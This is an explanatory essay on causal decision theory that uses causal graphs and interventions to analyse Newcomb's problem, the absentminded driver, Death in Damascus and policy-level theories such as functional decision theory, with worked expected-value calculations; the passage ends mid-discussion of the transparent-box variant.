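# Predictors and self-location in the causal graphs of causal decision theory

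## Causal graphs, interventions and two problem cases

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks each act by how well the agent should expect things to go if it learned that it had performed that act. The two theories usually agree, because an act that causes good results is normally also a sign of them. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices. Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophy in 1969.

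A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow represents a direct causal influence. These diagrams grew out of statistical work in the 1920s, notably by the biologist Sewall Wright, and are now a common way to represent the effects that CDT compares. Most everyday decisions are easy to represent this way. It is harder to represent decisions that something has already predicted, or decisions in which the agent does not know which of several identical choices it is making.

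### Variables, arrows and the Markov condition

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows the parts of a causal graph. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency. On those days she is likely to eat a banana, which she enjoys, and likely to get a severe migraine. She cannot feel the deficiency, and she doesn't notice a craving because she grabs whatever food is at hand on her way to work.

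Three variables describe her day: K for the deficiency, B for eating a banana and M for the migraine. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The graph has one arrow from K to B and another from K to M, so K is a common cause of B and M and is called the "parent" of each. An arrow from X to Y means, roughly, that changing X can change Y even when every other variable in the graph is held fixed. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller has included, since adding a variable halfway between K and M would turn one arrow into a chain of two. Graphs of this kind contain no loops, so no variable is a cause of itself.

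The absence of an arrow between B and M means that bananas neither cause nor prevent migraines. By the usual convention, it also means that B and M have no common cause outside the diagram. A diagram without K would need a double-headed arrow between B and M to represent the omitted common cause.

Probabilities complete the model. Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. What ties these numbers to the arrows is the causal Markov condition: given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of everything in the graph except its own effects. If Cheryl knew that she had the deficiency, her chance of a migraine would be 0.9 whether or not she had eaten a banana. The banana is informative only while K is unknown. The condition also lets the probability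 of a whole day break up into one factor per variable:

P(K, B, M) = P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K)

The Markov condition is an assumption about how well someone has chosen the variables. It fails when two variables overlap by definition, such as two sums that include the same quantity. It can also fail when a variable is too coarse. If migraines depended on the exact level of potassium and K recorded only "low" or "normal", knowing about a banana might still help Cheryl predict the migraine after she had learned K. Certain experiments on pairs of quantum particles also violate the condition.

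### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose a flatmate sees Cheryl eating a banana. On 18% of days she has the deficiency and eats one (0.2 × 0.9), and on 8% she eats one without having it (0.8 × 0.1). So the flatmate should raise the probability of a deficiency from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is then about 0.65. If the flatmate had instead seen Cheryl skip the banana, the probability of a migraine would be about 0.12.

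Now suppose that the flatmate tosses a coin each morning and, on the strength of the toss, makes sure that Cheryl does or does not eat a banana. Her potassium no longer has any say in the matter, and the banana is no longer a sign of anything. This is an intervention, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for it is do(B = 1). In the graph, an intervention on B cuts every arrow into B, gives B its new value and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the formula, the factor P(B | K) drops out:

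P(K, M | do(B = b)) = P(K) × P(M | K)

The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with or without the banana. Randomised drug trials use the same idea, since random assignment replaces whatever would otherwise have determined which patients took the drug.

The difference between 0.65 and 0.26 comes entirely from the common cause, K. Among days with the same value of K, seeing a banana and forcing one give the same probability of a migraine. An intervention on a variable changes things downstream of it but nothing upstream.

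### The formulas for CDT and EDT

Let A be the agent's act and U its utility, a number for how good the outcome is. CDT is the rule to choose the act a with the highest value of

E[U | do(A = a)],

the expected utility under an intervention that sets the act to a. EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest value of

E[U | A = a],

the expected utility given that the agent performs a. Both are averages over the ways the world might be, with different weights. If the agent has made observations before choosing, both formulas take those as given too, as in the versions that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set side by side.

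Cheryl gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. By the EDT formula, eating is worth about 1 − 20 × 0.65 = −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should not eat the banana. By the CDT formula, eating is worth 1 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat it. Many philosophers think EDT gives bad advice here, because abstaining only spares Cheryl evidence of a migraine without helping to prevent it.

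Treating one's own act as an intervention is a substantive proposal that came later than CDT itself. In David Lewis's earlier version, for instance, the agent averages over "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The graphical version dates from 1994, when Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the quarrel between the two camps was misplaced. In their view, the quarrel is about whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that both camps could then use the same formula with ordinary conditional probabilities, and would differ only over whether the acts in question are interventions. If Cheryl were certain that she was intervening, she would delete the arrow from K to B in her own picture of the morning,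 and the two formulas would give the same answer. Hitchcock took up the proposal again in 2016 and extended it in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that was right in 99% of past cases has already forecast this choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

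| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With utility measured in dollars, the EDT formula gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Intervening on the choice cannot change the earlier forecast, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is $1,000 more for any q.

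People disagree because the choice is excellent evidence about the contents of the opaque box but does not affect them. One-boxers note that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million. Two-boxers answer that the million is already in the box or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

The setting is fanciful, but its structure is common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a problem is Newcomb-like when an inferior act is correlated with a good state that the act does nothing to bring about. Examples include Cheryl's abstaining from bananas and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet can expect the other to make the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues add that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or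 oracular predictors, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code. In the causal graph, any part of the world can count as a predictor if a forecast of the agent's choice fixed its state, even if that part is not a mind.

Unlike Cheryl's problem, Newcomb's problem does not come with a complete causal graph. The standard statement gives the predictor's success rate but doesn't explain how the predictor achieves it.

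### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the other problem case, which has no predictor. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar.

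He would like to continue at the first intersection and leave at the second, but he has no way to carry out such a plan. His policy, meaning the rule, possibly randomised, that gives his act in each situation he cannot tell apart from others, comes down to a single number: the probability p of continuing at any intersection he comes to. The drive can end in three ways:

- he leaves at the first exit, with probability 1 − p and payoff 0;
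- he continues once and then leaves, with probability p(1 − p) and payoff 4;
- he continues twice, with probability p² and payoff 1.

The expected payoff, judged from the bar, is therefore

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Since the p² term is negative, the curve has its maximum there, with a value of 4 × 2/3 − 3 × 4/9 = 4/3. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. Even then, the driver gets home only two times in nine. He ends up at the motel four times in nine and in the disastrous area three times in nine.

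For comparison, always leaving is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 1.25. In an ordinary decision, randomising can do no better than the best of the options it mixes. It helps the driver only because he randomises afresh at each intersection, so he may act differently at two places he cannot distinguish. A single toss in the bar that settled what he did at both intersections would be worth 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by John Isbell, prove that absentmindedness is necessary for this effect. If an agent never meets the same indistinguishable situation twice on one path, some policy without randomness always does at least as well.

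The result that Piccione and Rubinstein found paradoxical is easiest to see when the driver has no coin. His best plan is then to continue always, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an intersection, he knows that he has been following the plan, so he thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, which beats 1. He therefore has a reason to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing that he did not foresee in the bar and his preferences have not changed. This reason is also unstable, because if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he must be at the first intersection, where leaving gives him 0.

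Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny any paradox or inconsistency between them. The case does not depend on bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading, also from Isbell, in which the "driver" is an organisation whose agents act at different times under a shared instruction.

### Not knowing where one is

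At the intersection, the driver may know the whole map, the payoffs and his own policy, but not where he is on the map. Philosophers call a belief about one's own position a self-locating belief. In a classic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* takes from John Perry, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and can still fail to realise who or where he is.

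Sleeping Beauty is the standard test case. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole procedure in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2, the coin's prior probability (halfing), and others answer 1/3, since heads accounts for one of three possible awakenings (thirding).

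The coin alone determines how often Beauty wakes, but the driver's policy helps determine where he is likely to be. A driver who always exits never reaches the second intersection, and one who continues with probability p reaches it with probability p. Decision theory in the tradition of Leonard Savage treats states of the world as independent of the agent's act, and Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" is not independent of the act at the first. Yet if the driver is already at the second intersection, nothing he does now can change that. *Absentminded driver*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, attributes CDT's difficulty to the combination of these two facts.

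Applying E[U | do(A = a)] to these cases requires answering two questions first. The first is what the graph must contain to represent the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and whether the forecast depends on something, such as the agent's policy, that the agent could count as part of its choice. The second is what do(A = a) means in the driver's case, where the agent does not know which act is its own.

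## Why a graph of Newcomb's problem needs the predictor

CDT needs a causal graph before it can rank acts. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call the theory underspecified because it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which the agent's act is a single node. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's formula recommends taking one box on some graphs and both boxes on others.

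Records of past players help show which graphs misdescribe the case. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett discusses a version of the problem by Sobel that includes such records. On a Monday, a rich psychologist offers the agent $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account if he predicted that the agent would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that the agent would accept. Of 200 earlier people, 100 refused the $1,000 and 100 took it, and he was wrong about one person in each group. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing.

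### The choice and the money

The simplest graph has two variables and one arrow, choice → money. In the records, the 100 people who one-boxed received $990,000 on average and the 100 who two-boxed received $11,000, the same figures the EDT formula gives. No arrow points into the choice, so intervening on it removes no arrows, and E[U | do(A = a)] equals E[U | A = a]. On this graph, CDT therefore treats the two averages as causal effects and recommends one box by a margin of $979,000.

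Leaving out Cheryl's potassium deficiency and drawing an arrow from banana to migraine would make bananas look dangerous in the same way. Such graphs break Barnett's condition that if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, the graph must include a common cause. The choice in Newcomb's problem does affect the money, but taking both boxes adds only $1,000. The remaining $980,000 difference between one-boxers and two-boxers reflects how the psychologist sorted people beforehand.

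A graph of Newcomb's problem that leaves out the forecast supports one-boxing. Two-boxers therefore need either a variable for the forecast or a double-headed arrow for the hidden common cause, even though they often say that the agent should ignore the forecast because it has already been made. With only the double-headed arrow, the agent can no longer tell from the records how much the choice matters, and has to know how the money got into the account.

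### The forecast as a separate cause

Suppose the graph is choice → money ← forecast. CDT now recommends taking both boxes, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any probability q that the psychologist forecast one-boxing. But the graph is still wrong because, by the Markov condition, it makes the choice and the forecast independent, as neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

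The records rule out the possibility that the forecasts were unrelated to the choices. Half of the 200 people one-boxed, so unrelated forecasts should have been right about half the time, however often the psychologist forecast one-boxing, but he was right 198 times. He could have had a high success rate without knowing anything about the individuals if nearly everyone had chosen alike, but the choices were evenly split.

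Independence also removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT that made the problem famous. On this graph, the choice is not evidence about the forecast, so EDT gives the forecast the same probability q for both acts and, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The graph leaves out the predictor's ability to predict, so it misrepresents the situation before an intervention on the choice. It is tempting because it shows what remains after the intervention.

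### A common cause of both

Something on or before Friday must have influenced both the forecast and the choice. Sobel's story doesn't specify this common cause, which could be a gene, the agent's childhood or the agent's responses to inkblots. MacDermott and colleagues call it the agent's predisposition. If C stands for it, the graph has arrows from C to the choice and the forecast, and from each of those to the money.

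The graph must also represent the psychologist's errors. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, points out that these could arise because the predictor has an imperfect view of C or because C does not fully determine the choice. If C determines the choice and the forecast matches C 99% of the time, the graph reproduces the records exactly.

An intervention on the choice cuts its arrow from C and leaves the forecast alone. If c is the agent's prior probability of having a one-boxing predisposition, then for either act

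q = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c).

With c = 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. With c = 0.9, the values are $892,000 and $893,000. The prior changes both values, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. The EDT formula, applied to the same graph, still gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, because the choice is evidence about C and therefore about the forecast. So one graph fits the records and leads to the usual recommendation under each theory.

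The same structure applies to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with the copy's act replacing the forecast. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, if the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

EDT and CDT would agree if the agent could observe C, because the choice would then give no further evidence about the forecast. Some philosophers have argued that agents usually can observe C, because the forecast rests on an inclination towards one box or two that agents feel before they act. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, replies that a predictor might base the forecast partly on whether the agent will follow through on the inclination. The choice would then still be evidence about the forecast after the agent had noticed the inclination.

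### An arrow from the choice to the forecast

Some people think that if the predictor never errs, C is the wrong addition and the graph should run choice → forecast → money. A commenter defended this view on LessWrong, under a post called *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*. The commenter argued that if the forecast rests on some third thing that always matches the choice, that thing is the choice under another name. If it can differ from the choice, somebody could fool the predictor, who is then not perfect. In the commenter's example, a being named Mentok takes control of a committed one-boxer after the predictor has filled the boxes, and forces the person to take both. If the million is still there, the predictor has made a mistake.

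On this view, the choice and the forecast are a single variable. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so CDT recommends taking one. CDT's reputation for losing at Newcomb's problem would then come from analyses that used a faulty causal graph.

Another participant replied by describing how a perfect forecast could arise. Suppose physics is deterministic, and the predictor recorded the state of every atom a million years ago and calculated what would follow. That state causes both the forecast and the choice, by separate routes, and it also causes Mentok's interference if there is any. The choice does not influence the forecast. But if the agent lets a truly random quantum event decide, no calculation from earlier facts can guarantee a correct forecast. The predictor must then either avoid such agents or have some magical access to the future. The participant agreed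 that in the magical case the choice does in effect cause the forecast, and one-boxing is trivially right.

The first commenter answered that a being with access to the whole of history can treat time as just another direction. But this only describes what the predictor knows, and complete knowledge of two events does not establish which influenced the other. Sobel's wording rules out magic anyway, since the psychologist makes the forecast on Friday, before Monday's offer, and has no crystal ball. Barnett thinks one-boxing is rational but still concludes that no arrow can run directly from the act to the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues add that an arrow from the forecast to the choice would be no better, since changing the forecast would not change the choice.

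The dilemma also conflates a predictor's reliability when events take their natural course with its reliability under intervention. In a graph where C fixes both the choice and the forecast without error, the predictor is always right when events take their natural course. An intervention is a case in which something other than C sets the choice. Mentok's interference is therefore an intervention if C does not include it, and the graph implies that the forecast would then be wrong.

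An arrow from the choice to the forecast means that the forecast would be right even under an unforeseen intervention. If we stipulate this, CDT recommends taking one box. But in the usual story, we are told only that the predictor has a good record. With a 99% reliable predictor, the graph with this arrow gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The graph with only choice → money gives the same figures, because removing the forecast from the first graph leaves the second.

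In a variant with two transparent boxes, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, so an arrow runs from the forecast to the choice. Adding an arrow from the choice to the forecast would create a loop, which causal graphs of this kind cannot contain. An agent who resolved to one-box only if the million was missing would also make every forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by letting the forecast depend on the agent's rule for choosing instead of on the choice. Functional decision theory and Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT likewise connect the forecast to what produces the act.

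### Whether deciding is intervening

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the quantity CDT uses. Researchers would find people similar to the agent who face the same problem, assign each of them an act at random, and record what they receive. The predictor must not foresee the assignments. If half the people have a one-boxing predisposition, about half of each group will find the $1 million. Those assigned one box will average $500,000, and those assigned both, $501,000.

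If the predictor foresaw the assignments, the averages would go back to $990,000 and $11,000, because each assignment would influence both an act and a forecast. Researchers could estimate the quantity that EDT uses just by watching people choose for themselves. The experiment also tests the disputed arrow, which belongs in the graph if unforeseen assignments still match the earlier forecasts.

A deliberating agent is not obviously like a subject in the experiment. Glymour and Meek propose that an agent should follow CDT's advice only if she sees her act as an intervention. Stern objects that an agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to see it that way. The predictor has been right about nearly everyone, and if she sees herself as intervening, she must see herself as someone the predictor cannot predict.

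Some arithmetic shows how confident the agent would have to be. Suppose she gives probability i to her choice being an intervention, whichever act she chooses, and has q = 0.5 for that case. If it is not an intervention, the forecast is 99% reliable. Conditioning on the act then gives

- one-boxing: 500,000i + 990,000(1 − i);
- two-boxing: 501,000i + 11,000(1 − i).

Two-boxing has the higher value only if i exceeds 979/980, or about 0.999. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that, depending on the details of Newcomb's problem, the agent can reasonably be unsure whether she can intervene, or certain that she cannot, and that she still faces a real decision either way.

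Two-boxers can reply, as Stern also explains, that perhaps a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the graph causes it, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent may then be almost sure that she isn't making a genuine choice, but should still decide as if she were. Schwarz thinks this is the wrong kind of freedom to require. If C fully determines the choice and the predictor has only imperfect information about C, then nothing in the situation could count as an intervention, but the agent still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Conversely, a random electrical disturbance in the agent's muscles could move her hand independently of C. This would be an intervention in the technical sense, even though she has no control over it.

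Conditioning on interventions can lead an agent to act only to get good news, which is the kind of error that CDT exists to avoid. Schwarz develops an example from Stern's earlier work. An agent knows that an intervention has no influence on a good outcome, but is unsure of the relevant chances. She thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. On one, the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses, but intervening is evidence for the first and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 if she doesn't intervene.

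The Markov condition also does not guarantee that a free act is evidence only about its effects if the agent already knows something about those effects. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because smoking then explains the low weight and makes a serious genetic condition less likely to be the cause. Even a freely made decision to smoke would be evidence about the baby's genes, which it cannot change. Gallow (2022) notes in *Decision and foreknowledge* that Hitchcock's interventionist theory departs from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge.

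Schwarz's remedy is to return to Lewis's dependency hypotheses and a similar theory by Brian Skyrms. The agent evaluates the act separately under each causal hypothesis H and weights the results by her present credences:

value of a = Σ P(H) × E[U | A = a, H].

The act cannot alter the weights P(H), so any evidence it gives about the hypotheses does not affect its evaluation. In Newcomb's problem the natural hypotheses are that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the predictor forecast two-boxing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better under each, and the formula does not use do(). The forecast still has to be represented, because the hypotheses differ about it. Schwarz later became more doubtful about combining this remedy with orthodox causal models, which would treat a forecast with a known success rate as part of a single hypothesis. Within that hypothesis, the agent should expect the predictor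 to have foreseen whatever she decides.

Stern instead requires that, just before a genuine choice, each option have the same chance. This would rule out a pair of hypotheses where one gives an intervention a chance of 0.9 and the other gives the same intervention a chance of 0.1, so the misleading evidence would not arise. But this assumes a demanding view of agency, since upbringing and personality seem to make some choices more likely than others.

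### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT needs the forecast in the graph but not its exact probability q, because two-boxing is better for every q. The probability does matter in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. Armendt (2019) uses the story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* to study how an agent's beliefs shift during deliberation. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, made up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, names either Damascus or Aleppo. The man dies if he is in the named city and lives otherwise.

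*Statistical Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong post, sets the value of survival at $1,000 and the cost of fleeing to Aleppo at $1. Suppose also that the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. The graph has the same shape as Newcomb's, with a common cause of the man's choice and the entry in the book, and no arrow from the choice to the entry. If d is his credence that the book names Damascus, then under CDT staying is worth 1,000(1 − d) and going is worth 1,000d − 1, so staying is better if d is below 0.5005 and going is better if it is above.

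An intervention on his choice leaves d unchanged, but his beliefs about what he will do affect d before he compares the options. If he assigns probability r to staying, then d = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r).

| Credence that he will stay (r) | Credence that the book names Damascus (d) | CDT value of staying | CDT value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $10 | $989 |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | $206 | $793 |
| about 0.5005 | 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
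| 0.2 | 0.206 | $794 | $205 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $990 | $9 |

A man who expects to stay has reason to leave. As he becomes more confident of leaving, he becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and then he has reason to stay. In Armendt's account, he may go back and forth for a while, but if he adjusts his beliefs gradually towards whichever option looks better, his beliefs settle at the point where both options look equally good. A graph with only the choice and the outcome would leave out this whole process. Using that graph, he would value staying at $10 and going at $9, and would stay to save the fare, as EDT recommends.

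A CDT agent could refuse to let its own deliberation affect its beliefs about the book, but this would lose it money. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that leaves its holder $10 ahead if he survives. If such an agent starts out thinking Damascus is more dangerous, it chooses Aleppo and buys the ticket. After choosing, it realises that Death is probably in Aleppo too, regards the ticket as worthless, and will sell it back for a cent. Armendt gives a more general reason for updating, which is that a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs the agent has when making it.

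### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if, according to CDT, an agent who expects to follow it would gain nothing by deviating. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem because an agent who expects to two-box has q = 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. One-boxing is not, since an agent who expects to one-box has q = 0.99 and could raise the expected payoff from $990,000 to $991,000 by switching. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor going is ratifiable, as the top and bottom rows of the table show.

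A randomised policy can pass where both of these fail. Suppose the journey has no cost and the man will toss a fair coin whose result the book cannot predict. While he expects to follow the coin, each city has a 50% chance of being fatal, so he sees no gain in overruling it. Armendt credits this solution to Harper but warns that it can change the problem. In Paul Weirich's version, Death punishes randomisers by finding them wherever they are.

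Without a coin, the man can't use the equal values in the middle of the table to choose where to go. In Armendt's account, he just has a tie to break. Schwarz observes that Skyrms sometimes treats the end of deliberation as having particular credences about what one will do, with no further process that turns the indecision into an act.

A case by Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *Dicing with death*, makes this resting point look unattractive. For a small fee, say $10, the man can let an unpredictable coin choose his city, which cuts his risk of death from nearly 1 to 1/2. At the resting point, CDT values each city at about $500 and the coin at about $490, so he should refuse the coin. Yet he knows that the book is right 99% of the time about people who choose for themselves, so if he refuses, he should expect to get only about $10.

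## Graphs in which an intention, a policy or an algorithm affects the prediction

In the common-cause graph of Newcomb's problem, something about the agent affects both the prediction and the choice. CDT intervenes on the choice, which does not affect that common cause, so it recommends taking both boxes. Several authors keep this graph's shape but argue that the common cause is something the agent decides. If they are right, deciding to one-box makes it likely that the million is in the box, without any influence running backwards in time.

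These accounts disagree about whether the agent sets an intention, a policy, the output of an algorithm or a whole decision theory. If the predictor is still right 99% of the time when an intervention sets the upstream variable, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they result from an intervention. Each account therefore has to show that the agent can set the upstream variable when choosing, and that the prediction depends on that variable.

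### Deciding before the forecast

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. Spohn starts with a "decision graph", which contains the agent's acts and everything else that matters to the outcome. No arrows point into the acts, and the agent assigns them no probabilities. In the usual decision graph for Newcomb's problem, choice → money ← forecast, two-boxing is $1,000 better.

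The argument for changing this graph is easier to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, he intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks his intention, and the reward depends only on its reading. By noon he will have no reason to drink. If he realizes this in advance, it is hard to see how he could intend to drink.

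Spohn adds a third kind of variable, a decision node, whose values are the combinations of beliefs and desires that lead the agent to act one way or another. A graph with such a node is a "reflexive decision graph". If the man makes up his mind at noon, the arrows run from the decision to drinking and from drinking to how he feels. The scan and the reward are on a separate branch that his decision can't affect, so he should refuse the toxin. If he makes up his mind before midnight, there is also an arrow from the decision to the scan. Deciding to drink then causes him to get both the $10,000 and the sickness, and the money is well worth the sickness. Spohn thinks a man who has really decided will drink the toxin at noon without reconsidering.

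The reflexive graph of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The decision has arrows to the choice and the forecast, and each of those has an arrow to the money. The agent sets the decision node, so the expected payoff under CDT is now $990,000 for deciding to one-box and $11,000 for deciding to two-box.

Spohn also considers the case where the agent leaves the decision node out of the graph, as ordinary decision graphs do. The graph must still represent the connection between the choice and the forecast, but an arrow from the forecast to the choice would disappear, because decision graphs delete every arrow into an act. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the choice to the forecast, against the order of time, and calls it a shadow arrow. It represents a hidden common cause and does not mean that the choice influenced the past. The resulting graph looks like the one the LessWrong commenter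 defended, but Spohn doesn't have to treat the choice and the forecast as a single variable.

All of this depends on the decision itself being the common cause. In 1982, Ellery Eells had drawn a graph with a decision node, but in his graph an unknown earlier factor influenced both the decision and the forecast. On that graph, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice, so she should take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person who has the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not have the desire and so should not smoke. Spohn thinks that Newcomb's problem resembles the second story. The comparison assumes that people can rid themselves of a desire by recognising that it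 is harmful.

Timing is also a difficulty, because in the usual story the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. Similarly, people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. The toxin puzzle does not have this weakness, since the scientist asks for an early decision.

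Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a quite different conclusion. Neal, who recommends two-boxing unless the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, allows for this by having the participant enter a separate room with pencil, paper and ample time to think once the boxes are full. Neal considers it crucial that this thinking happens after the prediction, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then no longer disagree.

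Neal's objection succeeds against the graph as Spohn defines it. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. Neal's participant therefore decides after the forecast, and the graph has no arrow from the decision to the forecast. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who reconsider, the forecast must depend on something that also affects how they reconsider. This could be their general way of reasoning, which they had before they heard of the boxes and still use in the second room. A graph can represent it with a policy node.

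### Three theories on one graph

In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism. The value of the mechanism is the rule that produces the variable from its other parents or, in probabilistic terms, the variable's distribution given those parents. The mechanism of an agent's choice is the agent's policy.

Setting a variable and setting its mechanism are separate interventions. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that then decides whether to offer the worker a job. If someone secretly overrides the firm's decision in one case, the worker has no reason to behave differently. If someone changes the firm's hiring rule and the worker learns of the change before deciding about university, the worker may choose differently.

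MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with arrows from the policy to the choice and to the mechanism of the forecast. Another arrow goes from that mechanism to the forecast. The choice and the forecast both affect the money. The graph no longer needs a separate variable for the agent's predisposition, because the policy explains why the choice and the forecast usually match.

The same graph serves three theories. The third is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. It tells an agent to choose the output that it would like its decision function to give wherever anything computes that function. If A is the act, Π the policy and O whatever the agent has observed, the theories maximise

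- EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o];
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o];
- FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)].

On this graph, EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and CDT recommends two-boxing, as usual. EDT treats the choice as evidence about the policy and therefore about the forecast, while CDT cuts the arrow from the policy to the choice. FDT sets the policy, which changes both the choice and the forecast, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

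On this definition, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It evaluates policies without using the agent's observations, and it counts some logical connections as causal. Unlike Newcomb's problem, two other problems can show which difference is responsible for one-boxing.

### Transparent boxes

In the variant with two transparent boxes, an arrow also runs from the forecast to the choice. The predictor has put in the million if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box. A policy has one part for seeing the million and another for seeing that box empty, and the predictor is 99% reliable about the first part.

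| If the million is there | If the million is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

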